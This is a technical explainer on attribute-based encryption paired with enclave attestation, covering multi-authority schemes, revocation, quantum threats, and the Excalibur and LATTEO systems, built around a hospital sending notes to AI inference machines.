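An optional fifth algorithm lets a key holder create a key with fewer attributes. An enclave could use it to give a helper program only part of its own access.

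### Why two machines can't pool their attributes

Suppose that the inference machine in the United States cooperates with a storage server in Germany. Together they have both attributes that the policy requires, but the issuer used a different *r* for each. If the inference machine has *r* = 3 and the storage server has *r* = 5, their shares give the exponents 10 × 3 = 30 and 2 × 5 = 10. Combining them gives

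2 × 30 − 10 = 50 = 6 (modulo 11)

To remove the blinding from the inference machine's pairing, the machines need 7 × 3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. For the storage server's pairing, they need 7 × 5 = 35, which is 2 modulo 11. Their result matches neither value, and they can't correct it because neither machine knows its own *r*. They could try every possibility modulo 11, but not modulo a prime of realistic size.

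This *collusion resistance* applies only to holders who each fail to satisfy the policy. A machine that satisfies it can decrypt a note and pass it on, or give away its key. An attribute key therefore protects the hospital only if it stays inside an enclave running software that does not leak decrypted notes.

Bethencourt and colleagues' security proof assumes an attacker who uses only the standard group operations and doesn't exploit the structure of a particular group. They considered a proof under more standard assumptions an important next step, and Eldefrawy and colleagues report that later schemes have achieved one. The basic construction also doesn't protect against attackers who submit altered ciphertexts and watch what happens when someone decrypts them. A malicious host can do this to an enclave, so a real service should use one of the known extensions that prevent it.

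### Several issuers

If there were only one key issuer, it would have to verify every attribute in the hospital's policy. A verifier can use a machine's quote to check its software, but not which country it is in. An auditor who visits data centres could check the country but might know little about the software. Multi-authority ABE lets the verifier and the auditor each issue keys for the attributes they check.

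The issuers can't run separate copies of ordinary ABE, because the American inference machine and the German storage server could then pool keys from different issuers. Chase (2007) solved this in *Multi-authority Attribute Based Encryption* by giving every key holder a global identifier that all issuers can verify. For a machine, this could be the processor identifier in its quotes.

In Chase's scheme, each issuer applies a secret function to the identifier. The result looks random, but it is always the same for the same machine, and the issuer uses it to generate the machine's keys. A central authority, which knows all these functions, gives the machine one more value that brings the total to a fixed secret. A simplified version, without the exponents, shows why mixing keys fails. Working modulo 11 again, let the fixed secret be 7:

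| | Software issuer | Location issuer | Central authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 = 7 |
| Machine B | 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 = 7 |
| A's software key, B's location key, A's central value | 4 | 6 | 5 | 15 = 4 |

With B's central value instead, the mixed keys would give 20, or 9, which is also wrong. The issuers don't need to communicate when they create keys, but the central authority can decrypt every message, which defeats much of the purpose of having several issuers.

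Chase and Chow (2009), in *Improving Privacy and Security in Multi-Authority Attribute-Based Encryption*, removed the central authority. Each pair of issuers shares a secret and uses it to generate values that cancel when a holder combines its keys. The scheme also lets users obtain keys without revealing their identifier. Otherwise, they would show every issuer the same identifier, and the issuers could combine their records into a profile. This privacy protection matters less for servers than for people.

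Both schemes require attributes from a fixed set of issuers. Lewko and Waters (2011), in *Decentralizing Attribute-Based Encryption*, let anyone become an issuer by publishing a public key, and let the sender combine attributes from any issuers in one policy. For attribute *j*, a machine with identifier GID receives the key

Kⱼ = g^(αⱼ) · H(GID)^(yⱼ)

where αⱼ and yⱼ are the issuer's secret numbers for that attribute. The sender splits two numbers according to the policy: a random secret and zero. Suppose the shares of the secret are 10 and 2, as before, and the shares of zero are 4 and 8, from the line 4x. From each key, the machine gets a share of the secret blinded by H(GID) raised to the matching share of zero. When it combines the shares, the secret comes out as 7 and the blinding exponent as 2 × 4 − 8 = 0, so the blinding disappears. If two machines pool their keys, the blinding terms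 contain different identifiers and don't cancel.

| Scheme | Central party | What each issuer provides | Dishonest issuers it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | Trusted authority that can decrypt everything | Keys for its own attributes, tied to the holder's identifier | Any number, if they can't supply all the required attributes and the central authority is honest |
| Chase and Chow | None when issuing keys | The same, with values that cancel across issuers | All but two |
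| Lewko and Waters | None after a trusted setup of shared parameters | One independent key per attribute and identifier | Any number, if their attributes don't complete the policy for some key holder |

All three resist any number of colluding key holders. Lewko and Waters' proof assumes that the attacker chooses which issuers to corrupt at the start, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks targets after seeing how the system is used.

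In Lewko and Waters' scheme, the sender's policy also determines how much harm a dishonest issuer can do. The hospital's policy requires both the location and inference attributes, so a corrupt location issuer could admit an inference machine in the wrong country but not a machine that lacks the inference attribute. If the policy required only one of the two attributes, either issuer could admit an unqualified machine on its own.

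### Size and speed

In Bethencourt and colleagues' scheme, each attribute in the policy adds two group elements to the ciphertext and two exponentiations to encryption. The hospital's policy has three attributes, so the ciphertext contains eight group elements. A policy with 100 attributes would need 202. Decryption takes two pairings for each share the machine uses, plus one for the final step. A German inference machine uses two shares, so it needs five pairings. These would have taken about 28 ms on the researchers' Pentium 4 workstation, where one pairing took about 5.5 ms.

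Suryawanshi and Sural (2024), in *Ciphertext Policy Attribute Based Encryption with Intel SGX*, ran ABE inside an enclave on an ordinary Intel processor. With 500-kilobyte files, encryption and decryption times rose linearly with the number of attributes, and the enclave added a little more time. For a short note and a short policy, encryption and decryption should take little time compared with how long a language model takes to answer.

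ABE's costs don't always grow with the number of attributes. *Attribute-Based Encryption Schemes with Constant-Size Ciphertexts* describes designs whose ciphertexts stay the same size, and other schemes reduce decryption to two pairings in exchange for larger keys.

### What the issuer can do, and what it can't undo

An issuer with the master key can give itself a key for any attributes. It doesn't even need to. It knows β and g^α, so it can raise C = g^(βs) to the power 1/β and pair the result with g^α:

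e(g^s, g^α) = e(g,g)^(αs)

The single issuer in a basic ABE scheme can compute the value that conceals *m*, so it can read every note encrypted under its public key, whatever the policy. This power is called *key escrow*. Using several issuers can divide it, and running the issuer in an enclave can make it harder to abuse.

Withdrawing a key is also difficult. In the passport pattern, a machine soon needs a new token, and a verifier can refuse to issue one. With ABE, the tablet encrypts without contacting anyone, so it can't find out that the issuer no longer trusts a machine. The usual remedy is to put expiry dates in the attributes. If the issuer gives the 50 machines new keys each day, a compromised machine can read new notes only until the end of that day, but every machine has to contact the issuer daily. Bethencourt and colleagues suggest a more flexible version that compares dates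 as numbers. A key can then open data encrypted on or before the key's expiry date, so the sender and issuer don't have to agree on exact dates.

In *Modern Family*, Bakas and Michalas handle revocation outside ABE. Users encrypt each file with a symmetric key, encrypt that key with ABE and store the result in an SGX enclave. Anyone who wants a file's key must first get a token from a second enclave, which refuses users on its revocation list. Revocation therefore takes effect immediately for new requests, but key holders must be online and the data's owner must trust more enclaves. A revoked user who kept a file's symmetric key could still read any copy of that file they obtained.

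Basic ABE has no forward secrecy. An attacker could record encrypted notes for a year, then steal one qualifying key and read all of them. Flexible expiry dates don't help, because a key that expires next month also opens everything from earlier months. If each day's notes instead require that day's attribute and the machines delete their old keys, a stolen key exposes only one day's notes, though a stolen master key would still expose them all.

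These limits may have contributed to slow adoption. As of 2022, Eldefrawy and colleagues knew of few widely used commercial products that used ABE. They mainly blame early schemes that couldn't easily add new attributes and lacked strong security guarantees. They say researchers have since solved both problems.

### Quantum computers and lattices

A large quantum computer would break pairing-based ABE. Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for finding hidden exponents, could calculate β from h and α from e(g,g)^α. Both inputs are in the public key, so an attacker could obtain the master key and decrypt every note recorded in the past. This is a practical concern even though no such computer exists yet, because patient records stay sensitive for decades.

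The main alternative relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Certain problems on these grids seem hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers have built lattice-based ABE since the early 2010s, including schemes that support much richer policies than combinations of AND and OR. It has stayed mostly in research because its keys and ciphertexts are large.

A quantum algorithm that Anthropic published in November 2026 affects the choice of lattice. It attacks problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption more efficient. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones when applied to current US encryption standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's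 lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the attack doesn't break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them.

The review group estimated how much computation the attack needs against the US standards, but not against ABE. The group also explains that the attack's advantage grows with the size of each structured component, which the standards keep fixed at 256. An ABE scheme that uses larger components for efficiency would need its own analysis. Unstructured lattices now look safer for long-lived data, but they would make ABE schemes even larger and slower.

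It is also unclear whether pairings face a more immediate threat. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in current use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery the next day but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

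## Excalibur: sealing data to a policy

Excalibur is an early complete system built on attribute-based encryption. It uses remote attestation to check each machine's attributes before giving it a key. *Policy-Sealed Data* (Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2012) presents the system, which was designed for cloud customers who worry that a careless or dishonest administrator could expose their data.

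Excalibur is older than the enclaves described so far and relies on TPMs, which don't isolate software. Its customers therefore have to trust the hypervisor, which must be a hardened version that stops administrators from looking inside virtual machines. The TPM shows that the machine started that hypervisor.

### Why TPMs suit clouds badly

A TPM can *seal* a secret, which means encrypting it so that only the same chip can decrypt it, and only after the machine has started the same software. This works well for a laptop, but a cloud provider may suspend a virtual machine on one server and resume it on another, perhaps because it switched the first one off to save power. The second server can't unseal the data, and neither can the first if the provider has upgraded its hypervisor in the meantime.

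TPMs are also slow. Santos (2013), in *Improving Trust in Cloud, Enterprise, and Mobile Computing Platforms*, cites tests in which one quote took 300 to 900 ms, and his own TPM took close to a second. A TPM handles one command at a time, so a malicious customer could keep it busy and delay everyone else. *TPM-Attest* (2026) reports that Intel's built-in TPM still takes an average of 2.1 seconds per quote.

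The third problem is that TPM quotes, like the ECDSA quotes described earlier, reveal the size of the provider's fleet. They also show which servers run software with a known flaw. In 2009, researchers made a rough map of Amazon's cloud and used it to place their own virtual machine on the same server as a chosen target. Santos warns that quotes would let outsiders refine such maps.

### From certificate to sealed data

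Excalibur adds a service called the *monitor*, which attests the provider's other machines and gives them attribute keys. Customers never see those machines' quotes. They choose a policy instead, such as this example from Santos and colleagues:

service = "EC2" AND vmm = "CloudVisor" AND country = "DE"

EC2 is Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, "vmm" means the hypervisor, and CloudVisor is a research hypervisor that protects virtual machines from administrators. The protocol has six steps:

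1. Certifiers link attributes to things that a TPM can report. One certifier signs a statement that the TPM with a certain key is in Germany. Another signs a statement that a certain measurement belongs to CloudVisor.
2. When a machine starts, the monitor sends it a nonce. The machine returns a quote that covers the nonce, its measurements and a temporary public key.
3. The monitor looks for certificates that match the TPM's key and the measurements. It combines their attributes into an attribute key, encrypts this with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine. A machine with no matching certificates gets no key.
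4. The customer attests the monitor once, and receives its public encryption key and the certificates that vouch for it.
5. The customer seals data under a policy, using hybrid encryption. This step needs no connection to the monitor or any other machine.
6. A machine that receives the data tries to unseal it with its attribute key. If its attributes don't satisfy the policy, decryption fails.

One of the paper's example machines runs CloudVisor in a German data centre called Z2, so it could unseal data under the policy above but not under another sample policy, which requires data centre Z1 or Z3.

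The temporary key in step 2 protects the attribute key if an administrator lets a machine start the approved hypervisor and send its quote, then quickly restarts it with different software before the attribute key arrives. The restart erases the private half of the temporary key, so the new software can't read the monitor's reply. For the same reason, machines keep their attribute keys only in memory that a restart clears, and must attest again each time they start.

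The machines don't have to check the monitor, because if an impostor sent them a false attribute key, that key wouldn't open anything that customers had sealed with the real monitor's public key.

Sealed data includes its policy. Before a host moves a customer's virtual machine to another host, it seals the contents under the same policy, so the customer's conditions still apply there. If the provider upgrades the hypervisor, a certifier links the existing attribute to the new measurement. The upgraded hosts keep the same attributes and can open data sealed before the upgrade, which ordinary TPM sealing wouldn't allow.

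### Two designs that the researchers rejected

In Santos and colleagues' first design, the monitor evaluated every policy itself. A customer would encrypt data with a symmetric key and send the key and policy to the monitor, which would encrypt both with its own secret. A machine that wanted the data would send this package back to the monitor, which would release the symmetric key if the machine satisfied the policy. The design needed no unusual cryptography, but they gave it up because the monitor had to take part every time someone sealed or unsealed data. The customer would also have needed a connection to the monitor for each piece of data.

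The Excalibur paper also considers giving each attribute its own key pair. A machine in Germany that ran CloudVisor would get one private key for its location and another for its software, and customers would encrypt with the matching public keys. The monitor wouldn't have to take part in each encryption or decryption, but machines would have to manage many keys to cover the combinations that policies might use. With ABE, each machine needs only the public encryption key and one attribute key. Separate key pairs would also lack ABE's collusion resistance, though the paper doesn't mention this.

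### One quote for thousands of customers

Step 4 still needs a TPM quote with a fresh nonce for each new customer. Without further changes, the monitor could handle only 0.82 quote requests a second, so the hospital's 10,000 tablets would need almost three and a half hours to attest it.

An earlier technical report, *Excalibur* (Santos, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2011), explains how the monitor combines requests. While the TPM is busy with one quote, the monitor collects the nonces that arrive. When the TPM is free, the monitor arranges them in a Merkle tree, the structure that transparency logs use, and the TPM signs a quote containing the root. Each customer gets that quote and the few hashes needed to confirm that their nonce is in the tree.

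Batching raised the rate to about 4,800 requests a second, enough to handle all the tablets in just over two seconds. At full load, each quote would cover roughly 3,900 nonces, and each customer would need about 12 hashes. But a customer whose nonce arrives just after a quote has begun must wait for that quote and the next one to finish, which takes about 1.6 seconds of TPM time.

Batching could also help newer hardware, such as the much faster AMD machine in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, which still handled requests one at a time.

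### How fast Excalibur was

Santos and colleagues ran their tests on eight-core 2.83 GHz Intel Xeon servers with Winbond TPMs. They repeated each test ten times and reported the median.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Attesting one machine after it starts | 0.82 s, of which the TPM quote took 96% |
| Delivering attribute keys to machines | About 633 per second |
| Making a key with ten attributes | 0.12 s |
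| Sealing 1 kilobyte under a policy with ten attributes | 128 ms |
| Unsealing it with ten attributes | 51 ms |

If 10,000 machines restarted together, one monitor issuing 633 keys a second could check them all in about 15 seconds. This is a projection from a test in which five computers imitated 1,000 machines. It also assumes that the machines have similar configurations, because the monitor makes one key for each configuration and sends copies to all the machines that share it. Making 10,000 separate ten-attribute keys would take one processor core 20 minutes.

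When sealing large amounts of data, ordinary symmetric encryption takes most of the time. Sealing 100 megabytes took about 1.5 seconds. The researchers also added Excalibur to Eucalyptus, an open-source cloud platform, by changing 52 lines of the code that manages its virtual machines. Saving, restoring or moving a virtual machine then took about twice as long, mainly because the server had to encrypt or decrypt all 128 megabytes of the virtual machine's memory. Creating a virtual machine took only 4% longer.

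A tablet in the hospital would be sending short notes, so ABE would account for most of the time spent on sealing. Sealing and unsealing 20 notes would take about 3.6 seconds at the speeds in the table. Schambach and colleagues took 1.16 seconds to attest a machine with TDX and a GPU, and a tablet that keeps its connection open has to do that only once. The comparison is biased toward attestation, because Excalibur ran on much older processors and the hospital's policy has fewer than ten attributes. A tablet could also seal one symmetric key and use it for several notes. Still, sealing doesn't always save time. It helps most when a client sends data rarely, is offline when it encrypts, or can't predict which machine will open the data.

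### What ProVerif proved

The researchers modelled Excalibur's protocols in ProVerif, the tool later used to find relay attacks on attested TLS. They assumed an attacker with complete control of the network. ProVerif proved that only a machine whose configuration matches the policy can unseal a customer's data.

The proof covers a model of about 250 lines, in which the TPM is simplified and encryption is perfect. It doesn't rule out mistakes in the 22,000 lines of C that make up Excalibur, and it can't show that the hypervisor is secure or that the certificates are true.

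### Physical access and certifiers

Santos and colleagues assume an administrator who works remotely and can restart machines, install software, read disks and watch the network, but can't touch the hardware. They argue that cloud providers already restrict entry to their data centres and usually give hardware and software work to different teams. Someone who did reach the hardware could do more damage than if Excalibur used an enclave, because a TPM leaves memory, including the attribute key, unencrypted. In the 2011 report, they also assume that the provider itself isn't malicious, so Excalibur addresses only rogue employees.

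Customers also depend on the certifiers. A TPM can't detect that someone has moved its server to another country, so "country = DE" stays true only if the certifier keeps track of every machine the provider installs, moves or retires. The provider may act as its own certifier. The certificates a customer receives in step 4 name whoever is responsible for each attribute, so the customer can decide whether to trust them. For the hospital, an outside auditor's certificate would be stronger evidence of location than the AI company's own.

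### When a key leaks

Excalibur can't revoke an attribute key that leaks. Instead, the customer or provider has to find all the data whose policy the key satisfies and reseal it under a policy that the key doesn't satisfy. Customers must also stop using the old policy for new data. Resealing is fairly quick because only the short symmetric keys have to be re-encrypted, but it can't protect copies of the sealed data that an attacker made earlier.

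Expiry dates give only limited protection against stolen keys. Santos describes certificates that expire, after which machines delete the attribute keys based on them and attest again. But the machines enforce the date themselves, and it isn't one of the attributes in the key, so a stolen copy continues to work. Building the date into the key, as Bethencourt and colleagues do, would be safer here, but Excalibur allows only attributes that don't change with time.

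Old software causes a similar problem. Santos acknowledges that the system can't withdraw an obsolete version's permission to unseal data. An administrator could presumably restart a machine with a hypervisor that was approved but later proved faulty, and still receive a valid key until its certificate expired.

### Policy-carrying data

Excalibur can enforce only conditions that a certifier can link to a machine or its software, so it can't enforce a rule that the provider must delete a note after a day. *Policy-Carrying Data* (Saroiu, Wolman and Agarwal, 2015) proposes using ABE for such rules in a different way, to give users a legal claim against a provider that misuses their data.

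One sample policy limits storage to a day, requires an encrypted disk and forbids sharing with third parties. The provider tells a certificate authority which attributes it has and receives a key for them. It can decrypt a user's data only if it has claimed to meet the user's conditions. Nobody checks the claim in advance, so the provider could still decrypt the data and sell it. If someone found out, the provider couldn't say that it hadn't known the user's terms.

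This requires much less of the provider, which needs no TPMs, hardened hypervisor or monitor. Saroiu and colleagues believe that decrypting under these conditions would make the policy legally binding, but courts would have to decide that. The user also has to discover any violation, which is difficult when it happens inside the provider's own systems.

The paper also allows the provider to be its own certificate authority, on the grounds that the provider would still have to create a key with the right attributes and so would still make the claim. With Bethencourt and colleagues' construction, however, the holder of the master key can decrypt everything directly, without creating an attribute key. A provider that did this would have made no claim to meet the user's terms, even though the policy was in plain text beside the data. The commitment is therefore stronger with a separate authority,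 which also has a record of the provider's claims that an auditor could check.

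## LATTEO: attribute keys as proof of attestation

Excalibur's monitor gives attribute keys to machines that pass its checks, but sealing data doesn't show a customer whether such a machine has opened it. LATTEO, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in February 2025, applies attribute keys to services that send replies. A client encrypts each request so that only an enclave with the right attribute key can open it. If the reply comes back under a key that the client put in the request, the client infers that an attested enclave handled it. Kumar and colleagues call this data-centric attestation.

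### Clients that come and go

Suppose the hospital's 10,000 tablets also use federated learning to train a shared model that classifies photographs of wounds. Each tablet downloads the model's current weights (the numbers that determine its answers) and adjusts them using its own photographs. It then sends the new weights to a server called an aggregator, which combines the weights from the tablets.

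Taiello, Gritti and colleagues explain in *Buffalo* (2025) that synchronous training has to wait for the slowest tablet. LATTEO is for asynchronous training, so a tablet might connect for a minute between patients, send one update and disconnect until the next day. If it had to attest the aggregator each time, the check would make up much of its work in that minute.

LATTEO also runs its aggregators on edge servers, which are machines close to the clients. Different companies may own these servers and buy them from different makers. Under ordinary attestation, each tablet would need software and reference values to verify every kind of enclave it might connect to. LATTEO instead uses a *coordinator*, an enclave that attests the aggregators on the clients' behalf.

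*End-to-End Security for Distributed Event-Driven Enclave Applications on Heterogeneous TEEs* (2022) had already described a similar component. Its attestation manager is an SGX enclave that checks programs on several kinds of enclave, using the appropriate method for each, and stores their keys. One suggested use is in vehicles, whose local networks may not always have an internet connection. LATTEO adds attribute-based encryption (ABE), so clients can encrypt data for the aggregators without contacting the coordinator. However, its protocols describe only SGX attestation, and Kumar and colleagues tested only SGX. The coordinator would need more checking code to support other makers' enclaves, but the tablets could stay the same.

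Since updates can reveal the photographs behind them, LATTEO's clients also mix computer-generated fractal images into their training to make reconstruction harder.

### From the provider to the aggregators

Three of LATTEO's five protocols prepare the service. In Protocol 1, the service provider (the AI company, in the hospital example) generates an ABE public key and the matching private keys. It also encrypts the coordinator and aggregator programs, each with its own symmetric key, so that edge servers can store them in advance without being able to read them.

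Protocol 2 turns an edge server into a coordinator:

1. The server downloads a signed package that contains a small starter program, the encrypted coordinator program and its settings.
2. The starter program creates an enclave and loads the encrypted coordinator program into it.
3. The enclave connects to the provider over RA-TLS. If the quote passes, the provider sends the key to the coordinator program.
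4. The enclave decrypts the program and runs it.
5. The coordinator opens another RA-TLS connection. If it passes again, the provider sends it an attribute key and the key to the aggregator program.

The provider attests the coordinator twice to prevent *enclave swapping*. In this attack, the host lets a genuine coordinator enclave pass the first check, then replaces it with a malicious one that collects the attribute key. With the second check, the provider sends the key only over a connection to an enclave that has just passed, so a replacement enclave would also have to pass to receive it.

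The measurement in the second quote doesn't change when the enclave decrypts and runs the coordinator program, so the provider has to rely on the enclave's initial code to reject any other program.

In Protocol 3, the coordinator attests each aggregator. An aggregator on the same machine as the coordinator can send a local report; otherwise, it sends a quote. The coordinator then sends the attribute key and the program key together over a secure channel, and the aggregator decrypts its program and starts work. Aggregators are therefore checked once, while the coordinator was checked twice, and they hold the attribute key before their main program starts.

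With one coordinator and 50 aggregators, the provider makes two checks and the coordinator makes 50, however many tablets there are.

### An update and its reply

Each tablet needs the ABE public key and the list of attributes, which it gets from the provider with the provider's signature. To send an update under Protocol 4, it picks a symmetric key *K* and calculates

C₁ = Encrypt(*K*, update)

C₂ = ABE-Encrypt(public key, policy, *K*)

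It signs these together with its certificate and sends everything to an aggregator. The example policy in Kumar and colleagues' paper is "Aggregation AND Microsoft", which presumably means an aggregation service on Microsoft's machines.

Under Protocol 5, the aggregator checks the signature, recovers *K* from C₂ with its attribute key, and uses *K* to decrypt the update. The update contains the weights before and after the tablet's training, and the aggregator adds a fraction of the difference to the shared model. If training raised a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and the fraction is a tenth, the aggregator adds 0.01 to the shared weight, even if other tablets have changed that weight in the meantime. The aggregator then encrypts the new shared model with *K* and returns it.

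A tablet that has just joined has no update to send, so its first request asks only for the current weights.

### What the tablet can infer

The host never sees *K*. If the reply decrypts correctly, the tablet can conclude that someone able to open C₂ helped produce it, which is called *implicit attestation*. Kumar and colleagues say the tablet may also request and verify a report on the enclave, but they consider this unnecessary.

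"Somebody able to open C₂" is not quite the same as "a sound enclave". To get from one to the other, the tablet has to assume that

- the ABE public key really came from the provider, since a host that substituted its own could open every request,
- the provider attested the coordinator properly and doesn't use its private keys to read updates itself,
- the coordinator gave the attribute key only to sound aggregators,
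- nobody has since stolen that key from an enclave,
- the approved aggregator program doesn't leak *K* or the update, and
- the encryption is secure and detects altered messages.

The last assumption depends on the cipher's mode of operation. Kumar and colleagues suggest AES-256, a standard symmetric cipher, but AES detects tampering only in certain modes. In other modes, the host could return random bytes, and the tablet would decrypt them into a meaningless set of weights.

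Even with a suitable mode, the host could send C₁ straight back to the tablet. It would decrypt correctly, although no enclave had opened the request, because LATTEO uses the same key in both directions. Well-written software should notice that the message contains the tablet's own update instead of a shared model, but the encryption would not detect the substitution. The usual remedy is a separate key for each direction, as in TLS. The tablet also needs a new *K* for every request, or the host could replay an old reply.

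With LATTEO, the tablet can also make this inference only after someone has decrypted its update, whereas with RA-TLS a tablet that receives a bad quote can withhold its data. The encryption and the provider's care in issuing keys protect the update, and the reply confirms only that a key holder handled it. A new tablet's first exchange is a useful trial because the request contains no private data, but its next request may go to a different aggregator.

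If no reply arrives, the tablet can't determine whether the host discarded the update or an aggregator used it and the reply was lost. Sending the update again could make it count twice.

### The scheme behind the attribute keys

LATTEO's ABE code comes from *APECS*, a 2021 system for edge servers by Dougherty, Tourani and colleagues. *APECS* addresses much the same problem, that clients can't know in advance which server will handle their data. In one of its examples, a driver shares dash-camera footage to help find a kidnapper's car but wants only the police to see it. The driver's device encrypts the footage with ABE and sends it out, and any authorised server nearby can process it.

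APECS doesn't use enclaves, so although only a server with permission can decrypt the footage, the server's owner can look at it too. Some of the same researchers later assumed APECS as the access control for Fides, a system for outsourced AI that detects false answers with the help of a small checking model in an enclave (Kumar, Aguilera and colleagues, 2024). LATTEO's contribution is to make attestation a condition for receiving an attribute key, so that successful decryption can serve as evidence of a passed check.

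Kumar and colleagues describe LATTEO's encryption as multi-authority ABE and cite Chase and Chow's scheme, which divides the power to issue keys among several authorities. Dougherty and colleagues use it that way in APECS, where the service provider and the local base station each have their own private key and a server needs attribute keys from both. The set-up line in LATTEO's Protocol 1 is almost the same, but *n* is the number of attributes rather than issuers, and a single provider runs the set-up and keeps all the private keys. As written, LATTEO therefore has one authority, which can read every update. This is consistent with its security claims, because Kumar and colleagues assume an honest provider, but clients don't get the protection that "multi-authority" suggests.

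The protocol and the cited scheme also put the policy in different places. LATTEO lets the client attach a policy to its data, as in ciphertext-policy ABE, but Dougherty and colleagues define the scheme as key-policy ABE, in which the sender attaches only attributes. A machine can decrypt if, for each issuer, the number of its attributes that match those on the data reaches a threshold fixed at set-up.

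Many simple policies still fit this form. Suppose one issuer handles services, another handles countries, and each requires one match. A tablet that labels its data "inference", "Germany" and "France" in effect sets the policy "inference AND (Germany OR France)". It couldn't set "inference OR Germany", because the scheme always requires a match from every issuer. Since LATTEO has only one provider, Bethencourt and colleagues' ciphertext-policy scheme would suit its description better. A version with several independent providers could use Lewko and Waters' scheme.

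Going back to two issuers might not protect clients from a dishonest one. Dougherty and colleagues state that a system with *N* issuers tolerates *N* − 1 dishonest ones. But Chase and Chow's guarantee requires at least two honest issuers, so it would cover one dishonest issuer only if there were at least three in total.

### How long clients waited

Kumar and colleagues wrote LATTEO in Python, ran it in SGX enclaves and compared it with the same application using RA-TLS. They first connected one client at a time to an aggregator on Microsoft's Azure cloud. These are LATTEO's average times in milliseconds:

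| Client | Total | Communication | Symmetric encryption | ABE encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-grade desktop | 593 | 565 | 2.8 | 28.0 |
| Consumer desktop | 784 | 759 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Raspberry Pi 3 | 1,089 | 1,048 | 14.0 | 12.7 |

ABE took at most 4.7% of the total, so a client would hardly notice it. The individual figures look less reliable. A Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, surprisingly finished the ABE encryption in less than half the time a Xeon desktop took. In APECS's tests, a more powerful small computer needed 20.6 ms to encrypt and 19.1 ms to decrypt, though the number of attributes may have differed.

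LATTEO was faster than RA-TLS on both desktops but not on the Pi. Kumar and colleagues attribute the Pi result to LATTEO's networking library, which starts background threads that strain a device with little memory.

They then increased the number of simultaneous clients from 2 to 200. Whenever one client finished registering and fetching the weights, another took its place. LATTEO and RA-TLS took about the same time with two clients, but with 200, RA-TLS's average time was nearly 1500% higher.

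The paper's abstract describes this as LATTEO "lowering average latency by up to 1500%", which can't be right, since a reduction of 100% would already bring the wait to zero. An increase of 1500% adds fifteen times the original amount:

RA-TLS time = LATTEO time × (1 + 15) = 16 × LATTEO time

RA-TLS clients therefore waited roughly sixteen times as long. Equivalently, LATTEO reduced the wait by about 94%.

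Because 200 clients were always active, dividing 200 by the average wait gives the number of clients the server could handle each second. If LATTEO's clients waited one second, for example, RA-TLS clients would wait 16, so the server would handle 200 clients per second with LATTEO and only 12 or 13 with RA-TLS.

### How much of the gap is due to ABE

The two versions differed in transport protocol as well as in how clients established trust. LATTEO ran over QUIC, a newer protocol that combines opening a connection with the TLS handshake. The RA-TLS version ran over TCP, which needs its own round trip before TLS can start. Because QUIC includes TLS 1.3, LATTEO's clients still performed a TLS handshake, but the certificate contained no quote for them to check.

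Kumar and colleagues traced the growing delay to connections that timed out and had to restart, especially between 100 and 200 clients. A few timeouts can raise the average substantially. If 95 of 100 clients connected in one second and the other five each waited through a 30-second timeout first, the average would rise from 1 to 2.5 seconds. It would then depend heavily on the timeout setting and on how the server queues new connections.

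Attestation itself probably didn't overload the RA-TLS server. In Knauth and colleagues' design, which Kumar and colleagues cite as their baseline, the server reuses one quote and the client checks it, so each connection requires little more work from the server than an ordinary TLS handshake. A LATTEO server must do an ABE decryption for each request, which may well be more work. The two servers also had similar processor use while handling updates, although that measurement may not come from the 200-client test.

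To separate the causes, the researchers would have to run RA-TLS over QUIC and LATTEO's encryption over TCP. A test with plain TLS and no attestation would show how many of the timeouts were unrelated to quotes. They used no load balancer for either version, to imitate a small edge site. That is fair for one server in a hospital basement, but the AI company's 50 machines would share the connections.

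The 200-client test used Azure's D16s v5 machines, on which Azure doesn't offer SGX, so its server may not have run in a hardware enclave.

The tests also don't measure all the work of setting up the service. Kumar and colleagues distributed the credentials beforehand and only partly implemented Protocols 1 to 3, reasoning that machines join much less often than clients send requests. This is sensible for measuring the client's wait, but it leaves the coordinator's speed unknown. If all 50 aggregators restarted after an update, they would have to queue for the coordinator. LATTEO's server also took about 30 seconds longer to start than the RA-TLS version, because the QUIC library had to create its threads inside the enclave.

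APECS's tests give a better idea of what ABE contributes. Dougherty and colleagues compared three ways of controlling access: ABE, signed tokens exchanged with the server over TLS, and a central cloud service that checks users. None involved enclaves. The averages over 1,000 requests, in milliseconds, were:

| | ABE | Tokens over TLS | Central cloud service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a server | – | 69.5 | – |
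| Network and system, including TLS where used | 5.8 | 79.5 | 252.0 |
| ABE encryption and decryption | 72.8 | – | – |
| Signatures, tokens and symmetric encryption | 44.3 | 37.2 | 9.6 |
| Total | 122.7 | 186.1 | 261.6 |

Not counting the time to find a server, the token version would take 116.6 ms, slightly less than the ABE version. ABE's advantage in this test came from letting the client send data without first choosing a server. ABE's calculations took up most of the network time it saved.

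Another test favours ABE more clearly. A desktop handled 22 requests a second with ABE and 14 with tokens over TLS. All the components ran on that one computer, so the figures include both client and server work. The gain of about 60% is useful but far below sixteenfold, so LATTEO's larger gap seems to come more from timeouts and the different transport than from ABE.

### Stolen keys and old enclaves

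Someone who steals an attribute key can decrypt any request whose policy the key satisfies. They also recover *K*, which they can use to send the client a convincing reply. Implicit attestation then succeeds even though no enclave took part.

All the aggregators under one coordinator receive the same attribute key, so a successful attack on the weakest machine exposes requests sent to any aggregator in the group. If the policy is as general as "Aggregation AND Microsoft", the key could also decrypt requests sent to other groups.

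The provider records which key it gave to which group, but none of the five protocols revokes a key. Dougherty and colleagues describe a way to revoke a server. The base station replaces its own key pair, gives new attribute keys to its other servers, and broadcasts the new public key to nearby users. Only that base station's servers need new keys. LATTEO has no such local issuer, so its provider would have to send a new public key to all 10,000 tablets. A tablet that missed the change would keep encrypting updates that the stolen key could decrypt.

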